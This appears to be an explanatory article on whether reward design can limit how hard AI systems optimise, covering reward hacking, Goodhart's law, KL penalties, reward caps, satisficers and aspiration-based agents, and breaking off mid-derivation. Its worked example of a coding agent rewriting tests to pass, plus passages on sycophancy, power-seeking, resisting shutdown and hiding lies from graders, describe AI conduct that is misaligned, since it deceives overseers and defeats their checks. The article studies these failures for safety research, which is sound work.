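# Can a reward function limit how hard an AI system optimises?

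## Reward, policy and optimisation pressure

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, tries something and gets a number, called the reward, for the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs this way for decades, and they now use the same methods to finish training large language models, which first learn by imitating text. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. Choosing one nearly always involves compromise, because what the designer wants (a helpful answer, software that works) is harder to score than something close to it. An agent that becomes very good at earning reward can end up doing things nobody wanted. Researchers disagree on whether a better reward function can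 prevent this, or at least keep it from causing serious harm.

### The training loop

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. The policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action. For an agent that repairs software, the situation is a bug report and the existing code, and the actions are edits to that code.

The reward channel is the whole path by which an outcome is observed, scored and fed back after the agent acts. For the software agent, it might consist of a program that runs automatic tests, a line of code that counts how many pass, and a file from which the training algorithm reads the count. Training then changes the policy so that edits that scored better than usual become more probable and those that scored worse become less so, and the loop starts again with the next bug. The network usually does not receive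 the score while it works, so the reward affects it only afterwards, through training.

Designers can write a reward by hand, such as the count of passing tests, or have a machine learn it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the standard method for language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Optimisation starts from the base policy, typically a language model that has already learned from human demonstrations.

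### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is a score that would rank outcomes exactly as the designer does. Designers can rarely write it down, so training uses a proxy reward that approximates it. Any difference between the two is called misspecification.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the points as their proxy, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average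 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as one of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This roughly means that the agent gains reward for each step forward and loses the same amount for each step back, so going in a circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets were not potential-based, because they gave a reward on every lap.

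In everyday usage, reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. This definition suits a single act, such as circling in a lagoon, but "intend" is vague. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a definite threshold for poor performance. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy for a self-driving car is typical human driving, the car is reward hacking when optimising for the proxy makes it drive worse, by the true measure, than an ordinary person. A policy that sometimes cheats but does better than the base policy on average does not count as reward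 hacking.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the stretch of training in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Before that point, more training improves both. In his course on training from human feedback, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert stresses that this is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model also scores well on new examples, but the proxy used to score them is faulty. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and in training that signal overpowered the main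 ones. The updated model did well on offline benchmarks and test users preferred it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

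*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets players who are worse than their height suggested (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). In the extremal variant, strong selection leads to cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when longer answers are better only up to a certain length. In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who changes grades without changing what students learn. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy, as in the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

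The variants differ in how much damage they do. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fraction of a point of true reward, equal to

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of every gain in measured reward is real. Well-behaved regressional error of this kind reduces the benefit of optimising harder, but it never makes the true reward fall. The true reward did fall in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so they concluded that something else was at work and attributed most of the decline to the extremal variant. They did not think their models were capable of the adversarial variant, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that are.

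The distribution of a proxy's errors matters as much as their average size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, that is, on how quickly very large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. A proxy can therefore be accurate almost everywhere and still be dangerous to optimise, if its few errors are large and occur where it gives high scores.

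### A coding agent with three plans

For example, a coding agent might have to fix a bug, with a proxy reward that comes from the project's tests. It could make an ordinary fix, make a careful fix that also deals with related cases, or rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the code does. The last option is realistic, because Lambert notes that models trained on programming and similar tasks today exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

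| Plan | Probability under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fix | 0.900 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careful fix | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewriting the tests | 0.001 | 1.0 | −1 |

The proxy is perfect for the two honest plans. It fails only on the plan that the base policy almost never chooses, but it fails completely there, because the bug is still in the code and the team has lost the tests that would have revealed it. A designer who checked the proxy against 100 plans drawn from the base policy would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

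The base policy has an expected true reward of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.099 × 0.8 − 0.001 × 1, or 0.618. An agent that always picks the plan with the highest proxy reward rewrites the tests every time and gets a true reward of −1. Between these two policies, moderate optimisation for the proxy reward can raise the expected true reward above 0.618, but much stronger optimisation lowers it towards −1.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

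Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy reward. The usual way to measure it is by how far the process has moved the policy from the base policy, in KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each plan, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_base).

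With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the base policy scores zero. One that always makes the careful fix scores ln(1/0.099), about 2.3 nats, and one that always rewrites the tests scores ln(1/0.001), about 6.9. The score grows only logarithmically with rarity, so a policy that always chose a one-in-a-million plan, a thousand times less likely than rewriting the tests, would score only another 6.9 nats.

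Best-of-n sampling applies optimisation pressure without training. The designer draws n plans from the base policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the base policy, and a larger n means more pressure. For the coding agent, the chance that at least one of n draws is the rewriting plan is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Chance of rewriting the tests | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
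|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.620 | 0.618 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.766 | 0.734 |
| 24 | 2.4% | 0.789 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.819 | 0.629 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.926 | −0.338 |

At first the pressure raises the true reward, because it mostly replaces ordinary fixes with careful ones. The true reward peaks at n = 24, where over-optimisation starts. This can't be seen from the proxy reward, which keeps rising. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the behaviour counts as reward hacking only from n = 107, where the agent starts to do worse than the base policy.

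Researchers often convert n into nats with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.84 for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws, as can happen with long passages of text. With three plans, the same outputs come up repeatedly, and the exact KL divergence for n = 16 is 1.42 nats.

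A third way to set the pressure is to penalise distance from the base policy. Training then maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from that policy, where the designer chooses β. The best policy under this rule, as Beirami and colleagues restate, multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the plan's proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the base policy, and as β shrinks towards zero the policy approaches the pure maximiser. The designer can also cap the distance directly. Aouad and colleagues use a budget K, the largest KL divergence allowed, and argue that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons the proxy is based on.

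The measures n, β and nats are not interchangeable. With β set to 0.1, the coding agent's policy lies only 0.47 nats from the base policy, a third of the distance for best-of-16. Yet it rewrites the tests 3.2 per cent of the time, twice as often as best-of-16, and its expected true reward is 0.635, compared with 0.734 for best-of-16. This happens because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the plans, whereas the penalty rule also uses the size of the scores, and the forbidden plan has the highest score. Because the size of the scores matters, doubling every reward while leaving β unchanged raises the pressure as much as halving β would, so a value of β can be interpreted only if one knows the scale of the reward it was chosen for.

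Real training shows the same mismatch. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further, in nats, than best-of-n sampling does for a comparable effect. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while under reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward, since a policy can drift in its choice of words without getting better or worse by either score. More worryingly, a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, though it gives clean trends within one method. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could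 typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far.

### What a designer can restrict

A designer worried about the third plan can intervene at three places. One is the size of the reward. A reward ceiling, above which better results earn no extra reward, would lower the 1.0 for rewritten tests to whatever figure counts as good enough.

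Another is the reward channel. The designer can keep the tests where the agent has no permission to edit them, or score only what happens before the task ends. The channel can also fail without any tampering. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. This failure came from the limits of what the human judges could see.

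The remaining option is to constrain the policy itself. A KL penalty, a KL budget or a small n in best-of-n sampling limits how far the agent can move towards plans that the proxy overrates, but does not correct the proxy. Ceilings and secure channels change the reward used in training but do not limit how far training moves the policy. People often describe all these measures as making an agent "optimise less", which causes much of the disagreement.

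Researchers take five main positions on what restricting the reward can achieve. Some favour a ceiling on reward, since an agent that has already received the maximum gains nothing by going to extremes. Others would keep the agent close to a trusted policy, whatever the reward, because they think harm comes from plans that such a policy would almost never choose. A third group would have the reward cover only a short period and arrive through a channel the agent cannot reach, so that long-range schemes gain it no reward. A fourth group holds that no fixed reward is enough, because every reward that people can write down differs from the true one somewhere and a capable optimiser will find where. A fifth group rejects an assumption behind the dispute, that a trained policy pursues its reward at all. In their view, training uses the reward to shape the network, and whether the network then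 becomes reward-seeking, choosing what it believes its grader will score highly, is a separate question that only evidence can settle.

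## The view that a ceiling on reward limits the agent

An agent goes to extremes because extreme results score higher than moderate ones, and a ceiling on reward removes that difference. A factory agent that earns no reward for paperclips beyond the first thousand gains nothing by taking over a second factory. The designer doesn't have to foresee which extreme plan the agent might find. The reward also only has to be an accurate proxy for the designer's goal up to the ceiling, which helps when the two differ at high scores.

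The simplest ceiling is a hard cap, which gives every result above some level c a reward of exactly c. A saturating reward keeps rising but gradually flattens out. Suppose the reward for x paperclips is x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 without reaching it. Ten paperclips for certain earn 0.5, while a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected reward of about 0.01. If the reward were the number of paperclips, the gamble would be worth 100 and the safe option 10. The flattening therefore reverses the choice, and gambles with a small chance of an enormous result lose nearly all their value.

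A satisficer applies the same idea to the choice of plan. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s for people who stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. In AI, it usually means an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold.

A homeostatic reward is stricter than a ceiling because it penalises deviation from a target in either direction. It is modelled on the body, which keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a range and is harmed by too much as well as too little. Pihlakas (2024) built eight small simulated worlds to test agents on such goals, and uses homeostasis for needs that have a natural limit and diminishing returns for things that have none, such as business objectives. Diminishing returns matter most when an agent has several goals. If the reward is a plain sum, the agent can ignore one goal entirely and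 make up the loss on another. If each extra unit of the same goal adds less reward than the one before, the agent does best by working on whichever goal is behind.

### Changes that make no difference

Making the reward smaller differs from putting a ceiling on it. Call the expected total reward of a policy J. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c turns each policy's J into cJ, so the best policy stays the same. If the designer divides the coding agent's rewards by 100, the three plans earn 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010, and the agent still rewrites the tests. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but an agent that can prolong an episode will collect the constant more often by doing so.

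Changing the sign of the reward, by contrast, changes what the agent learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of a program like AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. If it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes very good at winning. Swapping the two numbers makes it very good at losing.

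Potential-based rewards, which the CoastRunners designers could have used, also leave the best policy unchanged, whether or not it is harmful. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later counts. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and if the final potential is zero, the remaining term depends only on where the agent started, which it cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other bonus for moving between situations will change the best policy in at least some environments.

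Some training algorithms cancel the scale of the reward themselves. One is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which many developers have since used to train language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer. Four answers with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the three failures get an advantage of about −0.58 each and the success gets 1.73. If the success earns 0.01 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold and the advantages come out the same. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant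 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is very slightly off.)

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the effect of a saturating reward. Suppose three answers in a group earn 0.990 and a fourth, which exploits a flaw in the grader, earns 0.999. The flattened curve has made the fourth answer's lead tiny, but after the division its advantage is 1.73, as it would be for a lead of any size. A hard cap avoids this if every answer in the group reaches it, because the rewards are then identical, the advantages are all zero and training on the group doesn't change the policy. If the honest answers fall slightly short of the cap and the exploit reaches it, the exploit again gets a large advantage.

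The scale still matters under a KL penalty with a fixed β and no normalisation.

### A cap on the coding agent

The table applies several rules to the three plans from the coding example. The last row shows a homeostatic reward, which subtracts the distance between the test score and a target of 0.8.

| Reward rule | Ordinary fix | Careful fix | Rewriting the tests | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
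| Original proxy, r | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Rewriting |
| r divided by 100 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Rewriting |
| Saturating, r/(r + 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Rewriting |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Careful fix and rewriting tie |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | All three tie |
| Target of 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Careful fix |

With a cap of 0.8, the careful fix and the rewritten tests earn the same reward, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer rewriting the tests. It has no reason to avoid rewriting them either, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it follows the proportions in the base policy, it chooses the careful fix 99 times out of 100, but then the protection comes from the base policy rather than the cap.

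A careful fix ties with rewriting the tests only if it always works. Suppose it earns 0.8 only 95 per cent of the time and otherwise earns 0.6, like an ordinary fix. Its expected reward is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.79. Rewriting the tests always earns 0.8, so the agent rewrites them to gain an extra 0.01.

Without the cap, the agent would have gained 0.21 by rewriting, so the cap has removed about 95 per cent of the incentive. A pure maximiser would still rewrite, because it acts on a gain of any size. The reduction would matter if something else counted against rewriting, so a cap combined with a penalty for leaving the base policy is a different proposal from a cap alone.

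If the designer lowers the cap further, to 0.6, the careful fix ties with rewriting again, because it now earns the full reward even when it falls short. But the ordinary fix also earns the full reward, so training no longer favours better work. Any honest plan that sometimes scores below 0.6 still earns less on average than rewriting. Lowering the cap lets more plans tie with rewriting, but it never makes rewriting earn less than they do.

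The homeostatic target does better here. When every test passes, the score of 1.0 overshoots the target and reduces the reward by 0.2, so the careful fix has a higher expected reward. However, an agent that can rewrite the tests can make the score exactly 0.8. That plan gets the full reward every time, while a careful fix that falls short one time in twenty has an expected reward of −0.01. The target therefore does not penalise excessive measures taken to get the right score.

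### The argument from certainty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system might have the goal of making at least a million paperclips, with no credit for more. If it earns 1 for meeting the target and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability that it has met the target. The ceiling removes the incentive to maximise the number of paperclips, but the system still has an incentive to maximise that probability.

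A sensible agent will never assign a probability of exactly 1 to having made enough paperclips. It may have miscounted, some of the paperclips may be defective, or its sensors may be faulty. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, the chance of failure is 1 in 100, and each round of checking cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first round adds 0.009 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if the reward function doesn't penalise further checking, the agent goes on making spare paperclips, better counting machines and defences for both. Bostrom found the same problem with goals of exactly a million paperclips, or a number within some range, because the agent still has a reason to keep checking its count.

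Penalising the agent for effort would stop it from checking repeatedly. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, it would check once and then finish, because a second round would gain it only 0.0009. But the designer would then have to measure effort, including any work that the agent hands to other programs, and that measure is another proxy.

The danger of the search for certainty depends on what the agent can do. One participant in the discussion under *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a research plan by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, accepted that a system with a target of a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds, but argued that it might equally find its best odds in improving its paperclip business, without harming anyone. This is a fair point about weak agents, which would probably lose a fight with humanity and so have little reason to start one to make a modest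 target more certain, but it is less reassuring about agents that would probably win.

### What a satisficer permits

A satisficer that needs only a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target can stop there and does not have to raise that chance further. The weakness is that a threshold sets only a minimum. With a threshold of 0.75 on the uncapped score, the coding agent may choose the careful fix, but it may also rewrite the tests.

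Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2011 that the problem is worse if the agent can modify itself or build other agents. A maximiser will reach the threshold if anything can, so a satisficer can accept a plan to become one, or to build one and hand over the task. The coding agent, for example, could write and run a second program instructed to get the highest possible score. In most cases the satisficer is free to do this but has no particular reason to. However, if it can't find a plan that reaches its threshold, it has a reason to become a stronger optimiser.

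Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) reached a related conclusion by studying what they call retargetable decision rules. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if swapping the scores of two outcomes also swaps how likely the rule is to choose them. Maximisers are retargetable, and so are many weaker rules, including a satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes above its threshold.

In a simple example, an agent can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of nine others. Ten different scores are assigned to the ten outcomes in every possible order. A maximiser accepts shutdown only when shutdown has the top score, which happens in one order out of ten. The satisficer sometimes accepts shutdown when it ranks third or fourth, but sometimes rejects it when it ranks first, because other outcomes are also good enough. Averaged over all the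 orders, lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" leaves the proportion at one in ten. Turner and Tadepalli proved much more general results of this kind and concluded that agents following such rules tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open.

The theorem covers the range of possible goals and treats every way of shuffling the scores alike, but a designer doesn't pick a reward at random and can deliberately give shutdown a high score. So the theorem doesn't predict that a particular satisficer will resist shutdown. It does remove one reason for expecting satisficers to be safer by default.

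### Aiming for the middle

If the problem with a satisficer is that it has no upper limit, an obvious fix is to add one. Armstrong has described such an agent, the doubly bounded satisficer, which acts to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper bound. It generally won't turn itself into a maximiser of that score, because its expected score might then exceed the upper bound.

For example, suppose an agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks as its score. Always picking the larger number gives an average score of two-thirds, and picking blindly gives one half. An agent that must keep its average score within narrow bounds around 0.6 can pick the larger number 60 per cent of the time and pick blindly otherwise. It can't always pick the larger number, because an average of two-thirds would exceed its upper bound.

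Armstrong presented the design as a curiosity of no direct use. He found that the agent could still turn itself into a maximiser of something else, such as a function that equals 1 when the score is within the bounds and 0 otherwise. If it could not modify itself, it might prefer not to learn relevant facts, because knowing them could change its choices and so its expected score.

A limit on the expected score also allows an agent to choose randomly between extremes. Suppose the coding agent must keep its expected proxy reward between 0.75 and 0.85. It cannot rewrite the tests every time, because that scores 1.0, but it can toss a coin to choose between the ordinary fix and rewriting the tests. This scores 0.8 on average, but its expected true reward is −0.2.

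The SatisfIA research project, which grew out of Heitzig's approach, addresses this problem by giving agents an aspiration instead of an objective to maximise. In the simplest version, the aspiration is a number that the expected total of some quantity must equal. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. The range between them is the feasibility interval. If the agent's model of the world is correct, it can exactly meet any aspiration within the interval for its starting situation.

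The easiest way to prove this is to have the agent toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the maximising and the minimising policy. SatisfIA warns that such an agent would be catastrophic for safety. If people asked it to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The project's algorithm looks for less extreme actions. At each step, the agent picks one action with an expected result at or below its aspiration and one with an expected result at or above it, then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. After seeing what happened, it rescales its aspiration to fit what is now feasible.

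The project illustrates the method with a shopping trip. An agent at home can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time only two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its aspiration is an average of three apples. If it walks, it buys one pack. If it takes public transport, it can average from two to four apples, and three is halfway along that range. If it gets to the market in time, it therefore aims for 4.5 apples, halfway between three and six, and buys one pack or two with equal probability. Two-thirds of 4.5 is three, so the average matches the aspiration although no single trip has to produce three apples.

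The advantage of an aspiration is that, while usually only one policy or a handful can achieve the highest possible score, a great many can achieve one in the middle of the range. SatisfIA proposes choosing among them by general safety criteria, such as limiting how much the agent changes its surroundings.

Heitzig also answers the argument from certainty by having the user specify a probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that meeting the aspiration does not become an optimisation problem "through the backdoor". An agent that must succeed with a probability of exactly 95 per cent has no reason to run a tenth round of checks, since certainty would exceed the target.

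His critics raised two further objections. One was that any agent with consistent preferences maximises some utility function, so the idea of a non-optimising agent is incoherent. Heitzig replied that this is trivially true of any program, because one can define a function that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. But someone has constructed that function afterwards to fit the behaviour. He thought that what matters for safety is whether the agent or its training algorithm chose the behaviour by searching for a maximum.

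The other objection was that goals which differ from ours are the real problem, and optimisation is a distraction. On this view, a world that is 10 per cent paperclips and 90 per cent other things we don't care about would be no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig disagreed, because people might survive in the first world. He also described non-optimising as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and would also limit how much power any agent can acquire.

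The larger gap is between these designs and the way developers build AI systems today. SatisfIA assumes that engineers write the decision algorithm by hand, and it explicitly rules out a single large neural network that learns its own way of choosing. It also starts from an accurate model of the world and leaves the problems of learning one for later. Its guarantees hold for an algorithm that follows its aspiration by construction, so they would not carry over to a language model trained on a reward with the same shape.

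### Reward design as a subject of its own

Byrnes argues that researchers have hardly begun to ask what the reward should be. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward function and the rest on how to maximise it. Research on self-driving cars supports his complaint. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in papers from leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. Experts typically design such reward functions by trial and error, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*.

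A ceiling on reward doesn't address the flaw that worries Byrnes most. A designer may intend to punish lying, but the punishment comes only when someone detects the lie, so the reward function punishes getting caught. Capping the reward or the penalty doesn't change this, because an undetected lie still gets as much reward as the truth. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and events visible from outside, and he argues that almost all the reward functions in the literature are behaviorist. Hard caps, saturating rewards and homeostatic targets on a measured score are all behaviorist in this sense.

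Byrnes sees a possible alternative in human social instincts. People can feel pride when they imagine that a friend would approve of what they are doing, even if the friend never finds out. He takes this as evidence that the brain's reward function responds partly to thoughts, and that some reward functions do produce agents who care about others. He thinks nobody, including him, knows the right reward function, and that it would also be useful to discover that none exists. He is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns more like brains do, but he expects the problem to extend to language models if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their abilities.

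### Language models with bounded goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop at "enough" when the task plainly calls for it. It used four simple games and two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model played each game 10 times, for 100 steps each time. At each step the model read the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. The rewards for different goals appeared separately, so that the model could see which goal was going badly.

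In the sustainability game, the model harvests a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left. Starting from the maximum of 20 units, the model can take five units every step indefinitely. If it takes everything at once, only one unit grows back for the next step.

In the first homeostatic game, the model has to keep one quantity near a target. Random disturbances between −5 and +3 push the quantity down by one unit per step on average, so the right policy is to add back roughly what is lost. The model earns one point for each unit it consumes, but it loses 10 points per unit of distance from the target whenever that distance exceeds 10. At 11 units too high, the penalty is 110 points. A second version has two such quantities, which don't affect each other.

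In the last game, the model can divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with logarithmic rewards. The totals start at 110 and 120, so the first extra unit is worth 0.91 points on the smaller total and 0.83 on the larger. Over 100 steps, putting every unit into the smaller total would earn about 232 points, while dividing the units so that both totals end equal would earn about 337. The game also penalises imbalance. On the final step, a model that had put everything into one goal would earn less than one point for its harvest and lose 494 for the imbalance.

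Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give the fullest description of the results in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*.

| Game | What the two models did |
|---|---|
| Sustainable harvest | One let the resource build up but harvested too little, often in needless repeating patterns. The other took too much, though it never exhausted the supply. |
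| One homeostatic quantity | Both largely succeeded. |
| Two homeostatic quantities | Both often drove one quantity far beyond its target. One model sometimes consumed more at every step. |
| Two goals with diminishing returns | Both frequently put everything into one goal. An explicit hint to balance the two helped considerably, but some failures remained. |

The failures usually began after the model had played sensibly for a while, often for tens of steps, and while it still had plenty of space in its context window. Once a model had switched to maximising one quantity, it rarely recovered, even as the penalties grew larger than the gains.

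These results are better evidence that the drift happens than of how often it happens. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified it by reading the logs step by step, without an automatic detector, and with 10 games per model any rate would be rough. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would also mislead, because a model may maximise the first goal in one game and the second in another, and the two failures then average out to something that looks balanced. In a follow-up plan, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) proposed an automatic index of how often and how early models flip, to be measured across different models and settings. There appears to be no published run of the benchmark on newer models, and results from two small models from 2024 are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026.

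The models may also not have been maximising anything in the usual sense. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may gradually stop following its instructions and continue the pattern of its own recent answers. If the last few numbers were rising, the next one rises too, and the result looks like runaway optimisation. One could test this by deleting the history and showing the model only the current state, which Pihlakas points out is enough to play correctly. If the drift then disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause. Imitation alone doesn't readily explain why one homeostatic quantity was easy and two were hard, and another version of the *BioBlue* abstract describes this as an open question. The scoring may also have contributed. Both homeostatic games award a point for every unit consumed, so a model that attended only to that line of its feedback would consume without limit.

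The benchmark also does not test the main claim for bounded rewards, because nobody trained a model on them. The rewards appeared only as text in a prompt, and the models' weights did not change. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that earlier training is partly to blame for the models' behaviour. They note that Anthropic combined helpfulness and harmlessness as a weighted sum in one of its 2022 papers, which lets a large gain on one goal make up for neglect of the other. They suggest that developers apply diminishing returns to each goal before adding them together. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of reward, and having both play the same games.

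## The view that the policy must be tied to a trusted one

Capping the coding agent's reward at 0.8 gave it no reason to prefer the careful fix to rewriting the tests. Only the higher proportion of careful fixes in the base policy kept it from rewriting them. Some researchers conclude that the base policy should be the main safeguard. They would limit how far an agent's behaviour departs from behaviour that people already know to be tolerable.

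The argument starts from the trusted policy's track record. If engineers have reviewed thousands of its code changes and found no disasters, then disastrous changes are rare under that policy, even if nobody can describe them in advance. If training is not allowed to make any change more than ten times as likely as before, disasters can become at most ten times as common. The designer doesn't have to list the bad plans, repair the proxy or find out where it goes wrong. Unlike a reward ceiling, a limit on how far the new policy can depart from the trusted one works even if the proxy is wrong everywhere, although training on such a proxy would be pointless.

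Causing great harm also takes skill. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An agent acting at random would hardly get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. The danger comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong objective. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes is safe only if its capabilities are limited, and that limiting them by the right amount also gives valuable results. Keeping the agent near a modest base policy is one way to limit them.

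The drawback is that the limit applies to excellent plans as well as terrible ones. If the base policy would almost never produce a brilliant repair, the limit makes that repair rare too.

### How a KL penalty changes the policy

A short derivation shows why the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each base probability by e^(r/β). Write p₀(a) for the probability that the base policy gives to an action a, p(a) for its probability after training and r(a) for its reward. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

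Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / p₀(a)),

where the probabilities p(a) must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution, which handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β (ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

So ln p(a) equals ln p₀(a) + r(a)/β plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

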